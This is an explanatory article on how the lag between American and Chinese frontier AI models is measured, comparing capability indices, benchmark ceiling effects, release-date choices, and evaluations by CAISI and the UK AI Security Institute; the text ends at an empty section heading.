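# The gap between American and Chinese frontier AI models, and how followers catch up

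## How a lead in AI is defined and counted

American and Chinese companies develop nearly all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which write text and computer code, solve mathematical problems and carry out tasks on a computer. American companies have held first place since 2023. Chinese companies have reached the same measured level seven months later on average, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI capabilities. A *frontier model* is a model at or near the highest general capability available at a given date. A *fast follower* is a developer that reaches the leader's level soon afterwards, partly by learning from the leader's work.

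The length of this lag matters to the debate over whether the first country to build very advanced AI will keep its lead permanently, as some writers expect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a "decisive strategic advantage". A follower that is always a few months behind seems to weaken the case for a permanent lead, since it soon has whatever the leader has built. But that follower has also never been ahead, and a few months might be enough to make the lead permanent if the leader could do something irreversible in that time.

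Governments and companies already base arguments on the size of the lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in a 2026 essay that democracies can slow their AI development only as much as their lead over China allows. David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts", as the careers charity 80,000 Hours reports. Zilan Qian, a scholar at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks perceived threat drives the argument more than benchmarks do, which may well be true of Washington. But anyone who says a lead is too small still needs a way to measure it, and the usual methods give very different numbers.

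### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI (GPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok), which newer reports call SpaceXAI. 80,000 Hours divides Chinese developers into large technology companies, such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and a handful of startups. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) highlights the models of four Chinese developers: Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM), and DeepSeek, whose R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025.

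The gap between American and Chinese AI usually means the distance between the best model from each country, whichever companies made them. It is a poor guide to the typical company in either country. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the leading public model on one widely used ranking in late November 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the leading Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Newer models replace the leaders within months.

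### How a model is made

A frontier AI model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, divides model development into stages, two of which matter most here.

The first stage is pre-training. Developers feed the network a huge amount of text and other data, much of it from the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. A language model is mostly trained to predict the next piece of a text. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad general knowledge but has not been trained for a particular job.

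One large part of post-training is further training on selected examples, written by people or generated by another model. Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. The other large part is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to a score for the result. This method suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Developers also use it to train models to write out intermediate steps, called a *reasoning trace*, before they answer.

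Both stages need *compute*, the processing power available to train, test and run models. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training took about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67 per cent to 7. The 2026 figures are projections, and outsiders can only estimate how companies use their chips. Models that reason at length also need more compute each time someone uses them. A developer short of chips therefore has to limit the size of its models, its experiments or its service to customers, which is why discussions of the gap often turn to American export controls on chips.

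After training a model, a company can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through a website or programming interface, or it can publish them. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models this way, and most leading American developers do not. But Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as available only through an interface and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as open-weight. The gap between open and closed models is therefore not the same as the gap between China and the United States, although news reports often substitute one for the other.

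### Benchmarks, public and held-out

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Most measurements of the gap start from benchmark scores, which can mislead. If the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a high score then partly reflects memory. Developers also choose which results to publish. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it reported results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis by a pseudonymous commentator, counts 24 of them as tests of vision or of multi-step tasks and finds no serious test of mathematics among the rest.

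A *held-out benchmark* is a test whose questions the evaluators keep private so that models cannot have trained on them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), a US government body that tests AI models, used two when it evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. One was the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. "Semi-private" means that a limited number of outside parties may have seen the tasks. The other was PortBench, a test built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language.

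### Points, per cent and months

Writers state the gap in three ways. The simplest is the difference between two scores. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, for example, combines a range of benchmarks into one number. Tom's Hardware reported index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points.

The same gap is 28 per cent of the leader's score. The press often reports the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the trade site ChinaTechNews.com, cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap had shrunk from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 per cent. These figures and November's 28 per cent should not be read as a trend, because the models changed in the meantime, Artificial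 Analysis had just revised its method, and a percentage means little without knowing which test it comes from.

The deeper trouble with percentages comes from the ceiling. Nobody can score more than 100 per cent on a test, so as models improve their scores bunch together near the top. A common statistical model of test-taking, which evaluators borrowed from the study of school examinations, makes this precise. Let θ stand for a model's capability and δ for the difficulty of a task. The probability p that the model solves the task is then

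p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given gain in capability always multiplies the odds by the same factor. How much the gain raises the score depends on the model's starting score. The table shows this for a leader with three times the follower's odds on every task of a test whose tasks are equally hard.

| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in points | Follower's shortfall in per cent |
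|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 66 |
| 50.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 | 33 |
| 90.0 | 96.4 | 6.4 | 7 |
| 97.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The difference in capability is the same in all four rows. If the leader took six months to triple its odds, each row would represent a six-month lag, even the last, where the reported gap would be only 2 per cent. Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, which reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

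The ceiling effect also appears in real results. In CAISI's published scores, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 100 per cent of a set of competition mathematics problems and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 per cent, while on PortBench they scored 78 and 44. PortBench was also held-out, so the ceiling may not explain all of the difference between the two gaps. In a further check, scaling01 used scores on the Artificial Analysis index to predict scores on an index without a ceiling. First applying a formula that undoes the bunching of the Artificial Analysis scores cut the average prediction error by 37 per cent.

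The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no ceiling. It gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI fits statistically from results on many benchmarks. Index points are easier to compare across years than percentages, but they mean nothing to a reader who does not know the scale, so a third unit, time, is also used. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 7 points corresponds to roughly six months of progress. For models that do not write out their reasoning, the rise was 6 points a year, and at that pace the same 7 points would take fourteen months.

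Such conversions are rough. Epoch AI has put the gap between open-weight and closed models since January 2026 at 8 points, or four months, on average. At the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. That pace is probably a poor guide here because strong models arrive in bursts, and a jump at the frontier immediately widens the gap in points without changing the date when the leader passed the follower's present level. A lag in months is the easiest of the three units to understand and the most relevant to catching up, but it requires the most assumptions because it depends on the whole history of the leader's scores.

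### Looking back and looking forward

A lag in months can mean two things. Suppose an American company releases a model that scores 140 on some index in January and another that scores 150 in September. A Chinese company also releases a model that scores 140 in September. The *backward-looking lag* is the time since the leader first had the capability that the follower has now, which is eight months. The *forward-looking lag* is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current score of 150. Nobody knows the forward-looking lag in September, but if the Chinese company reaches 150 the following July, it will have been ten months.

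The backward-looking lag is a measurement, while the forward-looking lag is a forecast. If both sides improve along straight lines, the backward-looking lag equals the gap in points divided by the leader's pace, and the forward-looking lag equals the gap divided by the follower's pace. The two lags are equal only when both sides improve at the same pace. Even careful writers sometimes treat them as interchangeable. 80,000 Hours, for example, gives the backward-looking figure and then tells its audience to expect China to match today's American capabilities after about the same interval. That forecast is right only if Chinese developers continue to improve as fast as American ones did.

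Measuring backwards is also difficult because companies release models in steps. If the Chinese model in the example had scored 143, no American model would have matched it exactly. Counting from the next American model below, January's, gives eight months, which is too long, while counting from the next one above gives zero, which is too short. A straight line between the two American models passes 143 in the middle of March and gives five and a half months. scaling01, who describes this problem, reports the range between the two counts but prefers to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. This method treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing. However, the result depends on the shape of line the analyst chooses, and the averaging hides a sudden break in the trend, which an analyst might want to detect after a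 surprising release.

### Release dates and internal dates

All these counts need a date for each model, and analysts nearly always use the date of public release, although the model exists earlier. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, though scaling01 notes that it may not have been the version that launched. Epoch AI's tables give two dates for OpenAI's o3, 20 December 2024 for its publication and 16 April 2025 for the release of the version that Epoch scored. Estimates of how long a Chinese model trailed o3 could therefore differ by almost four months, depending on which date an analyst used.

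Release dates understate the American lead if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones before releasing their models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology, argues that they do. It says OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models internal for months, while there is evidence that Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. The author personally estimates that release dates understate the lead by about two months. Some understatement is plausible, since American companies also spend longer on safety tests, but the two-month figure is a guess. Bengio and colleagues point out that outsiders know very little about the systems AI companies use only internally.

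The right date depends on the purpose. The release date matters to a customer or criminal who wants to use a model. But a company that uses its newest model to help build the next one benefits as soon as the model works, whether or not the public knows about it.

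## What capability indices show about the gap

The average lag of seven months comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the Artificial Analysis index, a Chinese model released in July 2026 was less than two months behind. Much of the difference comes from which tests each index includes and how it weights them, and some comes from the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

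### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Few models have been tested on every benchmark, so a plain average would favour any developer whose model happened to be tested on the easy ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this with item response theory, a method from school examinations that relates a model's score on a benchmark to the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

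The formula has the same form as the one for a single task, with C for the model's capability and D for the benchmark's difficulty, but it adds a slope, α, for each benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When C equals D, the expected score is 50 per cent, so a benchmark's difficulty is the capability a model needs to get half the marks. The slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. Suppose two models, with capabilities of 140 and 150, take two benchmarks, both of difficulty 145. Their expected scores are 27 and 73 per cent on the first benchmark, which has a slope of 0.2, and 44 and 56 per cent on the second, which has a slope of 0.05. A few lucky answers could reverse their order on the second benchmark. The first separates the models much better, and the fitting procedure takes this into account.

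That procedure starts from a table of scores with many gaps and looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores. It needs some overlap between the models tested on different benchmarks. If older models were tested on an easy benchmark and newer ones on a hard benchmark, the few models tested on both connect the two groups. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index. Nobody sets their weights by hand, but people choose which benchmarks to include.

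The scale is arbitrary, since adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, which fixes the scale for every other score.

Old scores also change when new results arrive. Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 edition, and the same unchanged model scored 140.6 in the September 2026 edition. The difference equals about five months of progress at the frontier. A change of method may be part of the reason. The October edition gave some models several scores, depending on how long they could reason before answering. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, the index now uses each model's best result across all settings. Lag calculations should therefore use scores from a single edition.

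A more basic objection is that one number cannot describe a model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, deliberately uses the simplest possible statistical framework. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces the index's single capability score with four, partly because some tasks that people find trivial are hard for AI. If Chinese models were level with American ones at programming but a year behind at mathematics, a single score would show a lag of some months, which would be wrong for both subjects.

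### Chinese and American models

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model released so far and measures how long ago the American frontier was at the same level. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. When no new Chinese model appears, the lag grows by one day each day, so the average lag is higher than it would be if only release days were counted.

The largest gap, 14 months, comes from the start of the series. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model matched it until DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. This figure treats near misses as ties, since DeepSeek-V2 is 1.6 points below GPT-4 in the September 2026 edition. The first Chinese model clearly above GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, came out 18 months after GPT-4.

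The choice of rule matters even more for DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025. In the September edition, R1 scores 139.7, between OpenAI's o1-mini (136.6, released on 12 September 2024) and o1 (142.7, released on 17 December 2024). R1's lag is 4.3 months counting from o1-mini and 1.1 months counting from o1. If scores rose in a straight line between the two American models, they would reach R1's score at the end of October, 49 days into the 96-day gap, which gives a lag of 2.7 months.

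All three answers are defensible. Epoch AI appears to use the longest count, since it reports a minimum gap of four months and the shortest count would have produced a minimum of about one. Combining R1's score from the December 2025 edition with the newer scores for o1-mini and o1 would give 2.9 months. The error is small here, but it could be large for a model whose score has changed as much as Kimi K2's.

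The table applies the straight-line method to R1 and every later model that set a Chinese record, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Points behind the best American model that day | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (update) | May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Jul 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
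| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | Sep 2025 | 145.0 | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 146.5 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Mar 2026 | 149.4 | 9.2 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 150.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.8 |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

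The lag widened from the summer of 2025 to the following March, then narrowed. Its daily average from R1's release to 1 September 2026 is 6.3 months, close to the seven months that Epoch AI found up to December 2025 using a different rule. The lag in months has shown no clear long-run trend since early 2025. The gap in points was mostly larger in 2026 than in 2025, although Kimi K3 reduced it sharply.

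Whether China appears to be gaining or losing ground depends on the starting date. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, less than four weeks before R1, with a score of 133.1. From V3 to Kimi K3, the highest Chinese score rose by 15.6 points a year, faster than the American frontier's 14. From R1 to Kimi K3, it rose by 11.9 points a year. The second rate is lower because it leaves out the unusually large jump to R1.

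The same scores also give the forward-looking lag for American models that Chinese developers have since overtaken. China passed OpenAI's o1-mini after 4.3 months, o1 after 7.2, o3 after 9.4, GPT-5 after 8.0 and GPT-5.2 Pro after 7.1, and it passed Google's Gemini 3 Pro after 6.0. On R1's release day China was 2.7 months behind, but a reader who expected it to match o1 within 2.7 months would have waited until late July.

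These figures are not accurate to the decimal place. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for Kimi K3 runs from 154.7 to 159.7. If the American scores are held fixed, the lag is 7.3 months at the bottom of that interval and 3.8 months at the top. Most of the month-to-month changes in the table are within a margin of error of that size, but the rise from under three months to about eight probably is not.

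### Open and closed models

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with the best models of any kind. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months (3.5 before rounding), with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3. Its second estimate, which covered January to late May 2026, was an average of four months. The average gap in points was 7 in the first estimate (interval 0 to 14) and 8 in the second (7 to 11). The gap between open and closed models may have widened slightly, but the difference is well within the uncertainty of the first estimate, which also averaged across levels of capability rather than across days, as the second did.

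Open models were three or four months behind and Chinese models were seven months behind, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. One reason for the difference is that the best open model has sometimes been American. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was roughly level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, until o1-mini appeared in September 2024. Llama closed the gap between open and closed models for those weeks, but Chinese models were still behind American ones.

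The tie rule probably matters more. In the 2026 study, Epoch AI resampled the benchmark results many times and refitted the index each time. An open model counted as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of these trials. This test is generous, because a model that is probably worse can still pass. When Epoch AI required the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The table above shows about the same lag for that spring's Chinese models, which were the best open models at the time. The headline figures of four and seven months therefore disagree much less than they appear to.

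### Kimi K3 on two indices

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, restarted the argument over whether China had caught up. scaling01 measured the model's lag on two indices with the same method and got very different results.

| Measure of Kimi K3's lag | Artificial Analysis | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Between the nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months |
| Between the two countries' trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |

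scaling01 had to estimate Kimi K3's score on the ECI from the results available at the time, and arrived at 155.5. Epoch AI later gave it 157.3. The newer score still lies between the same two American models, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months survives the correction.

The indices disagree because Kimi K3 is much better at some things than others. It led every other model, including Claude Fable 5, on WebDev Arena, where models compete to build appealing web pages. It matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing fast low-level code for AI chips. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Its lag therefore ranged from nothing to more than seven months, depending on the subject. Multi-step agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index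 at the time, while Kimi K3's ECI score included two levels of FrontierMath.

scaling01 argues that the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. The index also ignores how hard each benchmark is and how well it separates strong models. This criticism is fair, but it does not make the shorter lag wrong, because a software company choosing a model in July 2026 could have got something close to the best available from Moonshot. The ECI is the better guide to whether Chinese laboratories can do everything American ones can, because a developer cannot raise its score as much by concentrating on a few commercially valuable skills.

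The two indices also give different forecasts. When scaling01 extended the trend lines on the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models overtook American ones in late 2027, and Moonshot overtook Anthropic in February 2027. On the ECI, the lines for the two countries never crossed. The author also estimated how long China would need to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. The Chinese trend reached that model's level in March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a 90 per cent range of about 9 to 14 months. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai reached it in late December 2026, a lag of a little under nine months.

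These dates assume that each trend continues and that Mythos Preview scores 161, an estimate scaling01 derived from Anthropic's own version of the index. Still, nine months is consistent with the six to nine months that Chinese developers needed to catch up with most of the American record-holders since o1. Eleven months would be slower than any case listed above.

Results from the next few weeks suggest that Kimi K3 was not a lucky exception, though scaling01 acknowledges that it could have been. By mid-August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had scored 156.4 on the Epoch AI index and a new version of DeepSeek V4 Pro had scored 155.2, both higher than any Chinese model before Kimi K3. On the straight-line method, they were 5.8 and 7.9 months behind when they came out, so three Chinese companies had improved at around the same time without closing the gap.

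### Artificial Analysis over time

The Artificial Analysis index showed a short lag in 2025 as well. AI Info Trend's *How China’s AI Labs Are Closing the Gap with the US in Q2 2025*, a summary of a report by the index's makers, says the gap shrank from more than a year, following ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, to less than three months by the second quarter of 2025. The leading Chinese model at that point, the May update of DeepSeek-R1, was 5.7 months behind on the ECI. In both years, the measured lag on Artificial Analysis was about half the lag on the ECI, or less.

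These scores do not form one continuous series, because the index changed. The 2025 version combined seven benchmarks of knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, but left out the long agent tasks that had become important by July 2026. The makers revised the index again before late November, when Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed Claude Fable 5.2 by 18 points. The earlier evidence suggests that the gap narrowed until the summer of 2026. It is unclear how much of the November gap comes from the new method, but its size makes the forecast that Moonshot will overtake Anthropic by February 2027 look poor. Moonshot would have to close the gap in about three months, even if Anthropic made no progress.

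### Votes and self-reported scores

The gap is smallest on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, puts the difference between the best American and Chinese models there at 2.7 per cent. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings is meaningful. If the leader has a rating of 1,500, then 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, and the leader should win roughly 56 votes in 100 against the follower. Adding 1,000 to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6 per cent without changing how often the leader wins.

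A 56 to 44 split suggests that ordinary users would often struggle to tell the two models apart. But most people's questions are well within the ability of both, and voters judge what they can see, such as clarity and style. A model could be far behind at difficult mathematics and still lose few votes. The figure is also a single measurement, so it cannot show whether the gap on Arena is growing or shrinking.

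SPAR (2026), a research programme in AI safety, compared three measures of the frontier gap and found that the largest estimate was nearly five times the smallest. It also compared developers' own benchmark results with independent ones in 194 cases, and the developers' results were 5.0 percentage points higher on average. The size of this inflation did not differ by a statistically significant amount between American and Chinese developers. Inflated self-reporting is common, but it probably does not explain why China looks so close on some measures.

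Another possible cause is that developers train models to do well on well-known public tests. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do relatively worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and thinks open-weight developers may work harder to raise public scores. If so, lags calculated from public results are too short. American government evaluators, who used held-out tests, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. The straight-line method gives it a slightly longer lag on the ECI, 9.1 months, which is mildly reassuring. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days earlier, was only 6.1 months behind by the same method, so the choice of Chinese model changed the estimate more than the choice of test did.

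## What government evaluators found when they tested Chinese models

Two government bodies run their own tests on Chinese models instead of relying on the scores that developers choose to publish. CAISI, part of the US Department of Commerce, has released evaluations of models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai since September 2025. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has concentrated on hacking. Their 2026 estimates of how far Chinese models lag range from four months, for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on short hacking tasks, to eight months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro on a broad set of tests.

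### DeepSeek and Kimi models in 2025

CAISI first tested three DeepSeek models: R1, its May 2025 update, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, a summary from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. V3.1 was the best of the three, but the best American model beat it on almost every test. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20 per cent more tasks.

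CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out on 6 November, and published the model's scores beside the earlier ones. The table shows most of these scores, as percentages of tasks solved.

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | Kimi K2 Thinking | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench | Hacking | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 50.5 | 36.7 |
| Cybench | Hacking | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
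| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 56.2 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.3 | 89.0 |
| GPQA | Science | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 93.1 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 84.3 | 77.6 |

In mathematics, both Chinese models beat Opus 4, and Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of the two tests. In hacking and software engineering, Kimi K2 Thinking was behind Opus 4, a model more than five months older. CAISI called it the most capable Chinese model so far but only a modest improvement on V3.1. That description fits most of the results in the table, but the 14-point rise on CVE-Bench is more than a modest improvement.

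CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation also found that one American model cost 35 per cent less on average than V3.1 for similar performance on 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies the American model as GPT-5 mini. CAISI published no cost comparison for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI published its most detailed estimate of the lag on 1 May 2026, a week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro. The evaluators used nine benchmarks, two of them held-out, in five domains. They committed to these benchmarks beforehand, so they could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly.

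| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
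| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| All | CAISI's overall rating | 1,260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

CAISI produced the overall rating by fitting the single-task formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, some of them older. In this formula, success depends only on a model's capability and a task's difficulty. Unlike the ECI's formula, it has no slope, so it treats every question as equally good at separating strong models from weak ones. The five domains count equally, as do the benchmarks within each domain.

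On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scores 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are about 14 times as high. By this formula, if V4 Pro has a 50 per cent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 per cent chance.

CAISI then converted the rating into a backward-looking lag by checking when an American model had reached the same level. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's best models, and these too showed the American frontier roughly eight months ahead.

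The margin of error on V4 Pro's rating is plus or minus 28 points. If GPT-5 also rates about 800, the American frontier gained 460 points in those eight months, so 28 points equal about two weeks of progress. Random variation in the model's answers therefore has little effect on the result. The choice of tests has a much larger effect, because V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests but scored 14 to 17 points lower on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

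CAISI calculated that DeepSeek's published benchmark results would put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But according to *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations, DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical paper that the model is about three to six months behind. The real disagreement is therefore between DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months and CAISI's estimate of eight.

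The 2025 result on cost had reversed. Counting only the tasks that both models solved, CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more.

### Public and held-out scores

GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 34 points on PortBench and 33 on ARC-AGI-2, but by an average of only 4 points on six of the seven public tests. DeepSeek's training data may have contained public test questions or close imitations of them, which would help explain the smaller gap.

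The ceiling effect explains some of the contrast, especially in mathematics, but not all of it. Neither model scored close to 100 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified or FrontierScience, yet GPT-5.5's odds of success were only 1.3 to 1.5 times V4 Pro's on those tests, compared with about 4.5 times on the two held-out tests.

But the widest gap, 39 points, was on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI later described as public. CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from a sample of the puzzles, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The American model GPT-5.4 mini shows the same pattern as V4 Pro. It was 8 points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified and 37 points behind on PortBench.

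A simpler explanation is that the tests with large gaps are harder, so less capable models from either country fall behind on them. Leaked questions may still have helped V4 Pro, but these scores don't prove it. Either way, a buyer who looked only at the usual public tests would think V4 Pro was much closer to GPT-5.5 than it was.

The ranking of American models can also depend on the test. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by 87 per cent to 81 on SWE-Bench Verified but lost to it by 61 per cent to 78 on PortBench, though both tests are meant to measure software engineering.

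### GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time and put its overall level near that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025. In hacking it was close to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in February. Z.ai had described the model's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, well below Opus 4.6 and no better than V4 Pro.

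CAISI changed its tests between the two evaluations, so the results don't establish that China gained two months on the United States in less than two months. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, one of V4 Pro's worst tests, which left abstract reasoning untested, and added a hacking test, ExploitBench. Small choices in how the tests are run also affect scores. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics problems, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. CAISI published no cost comparison for GLM-5.2.

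### The British study of hacking

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. Its main test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software and breaking codes. The easiest tasks suit someone with technical training but little security experience, and the hardest usually need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. UK AISI then found the closed model with the most similar success rate and counted the months between the two models' release dates.

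GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

UK AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack on their own. The exercise, called "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking even when it was released.

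UK AISI summarised these results as a lag of four to seven months. That range fits GLM-5.2 well but is too short for V4 Pro, whose lag in the long attack must have been more than seven months. UK AISI treats the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also thinks its set-up slightly underestimates open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

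UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap in hacking appeared to be closing. The older figures come from internal tests that outsiders cannot check. UK AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results.

### Objections to the American evaluations

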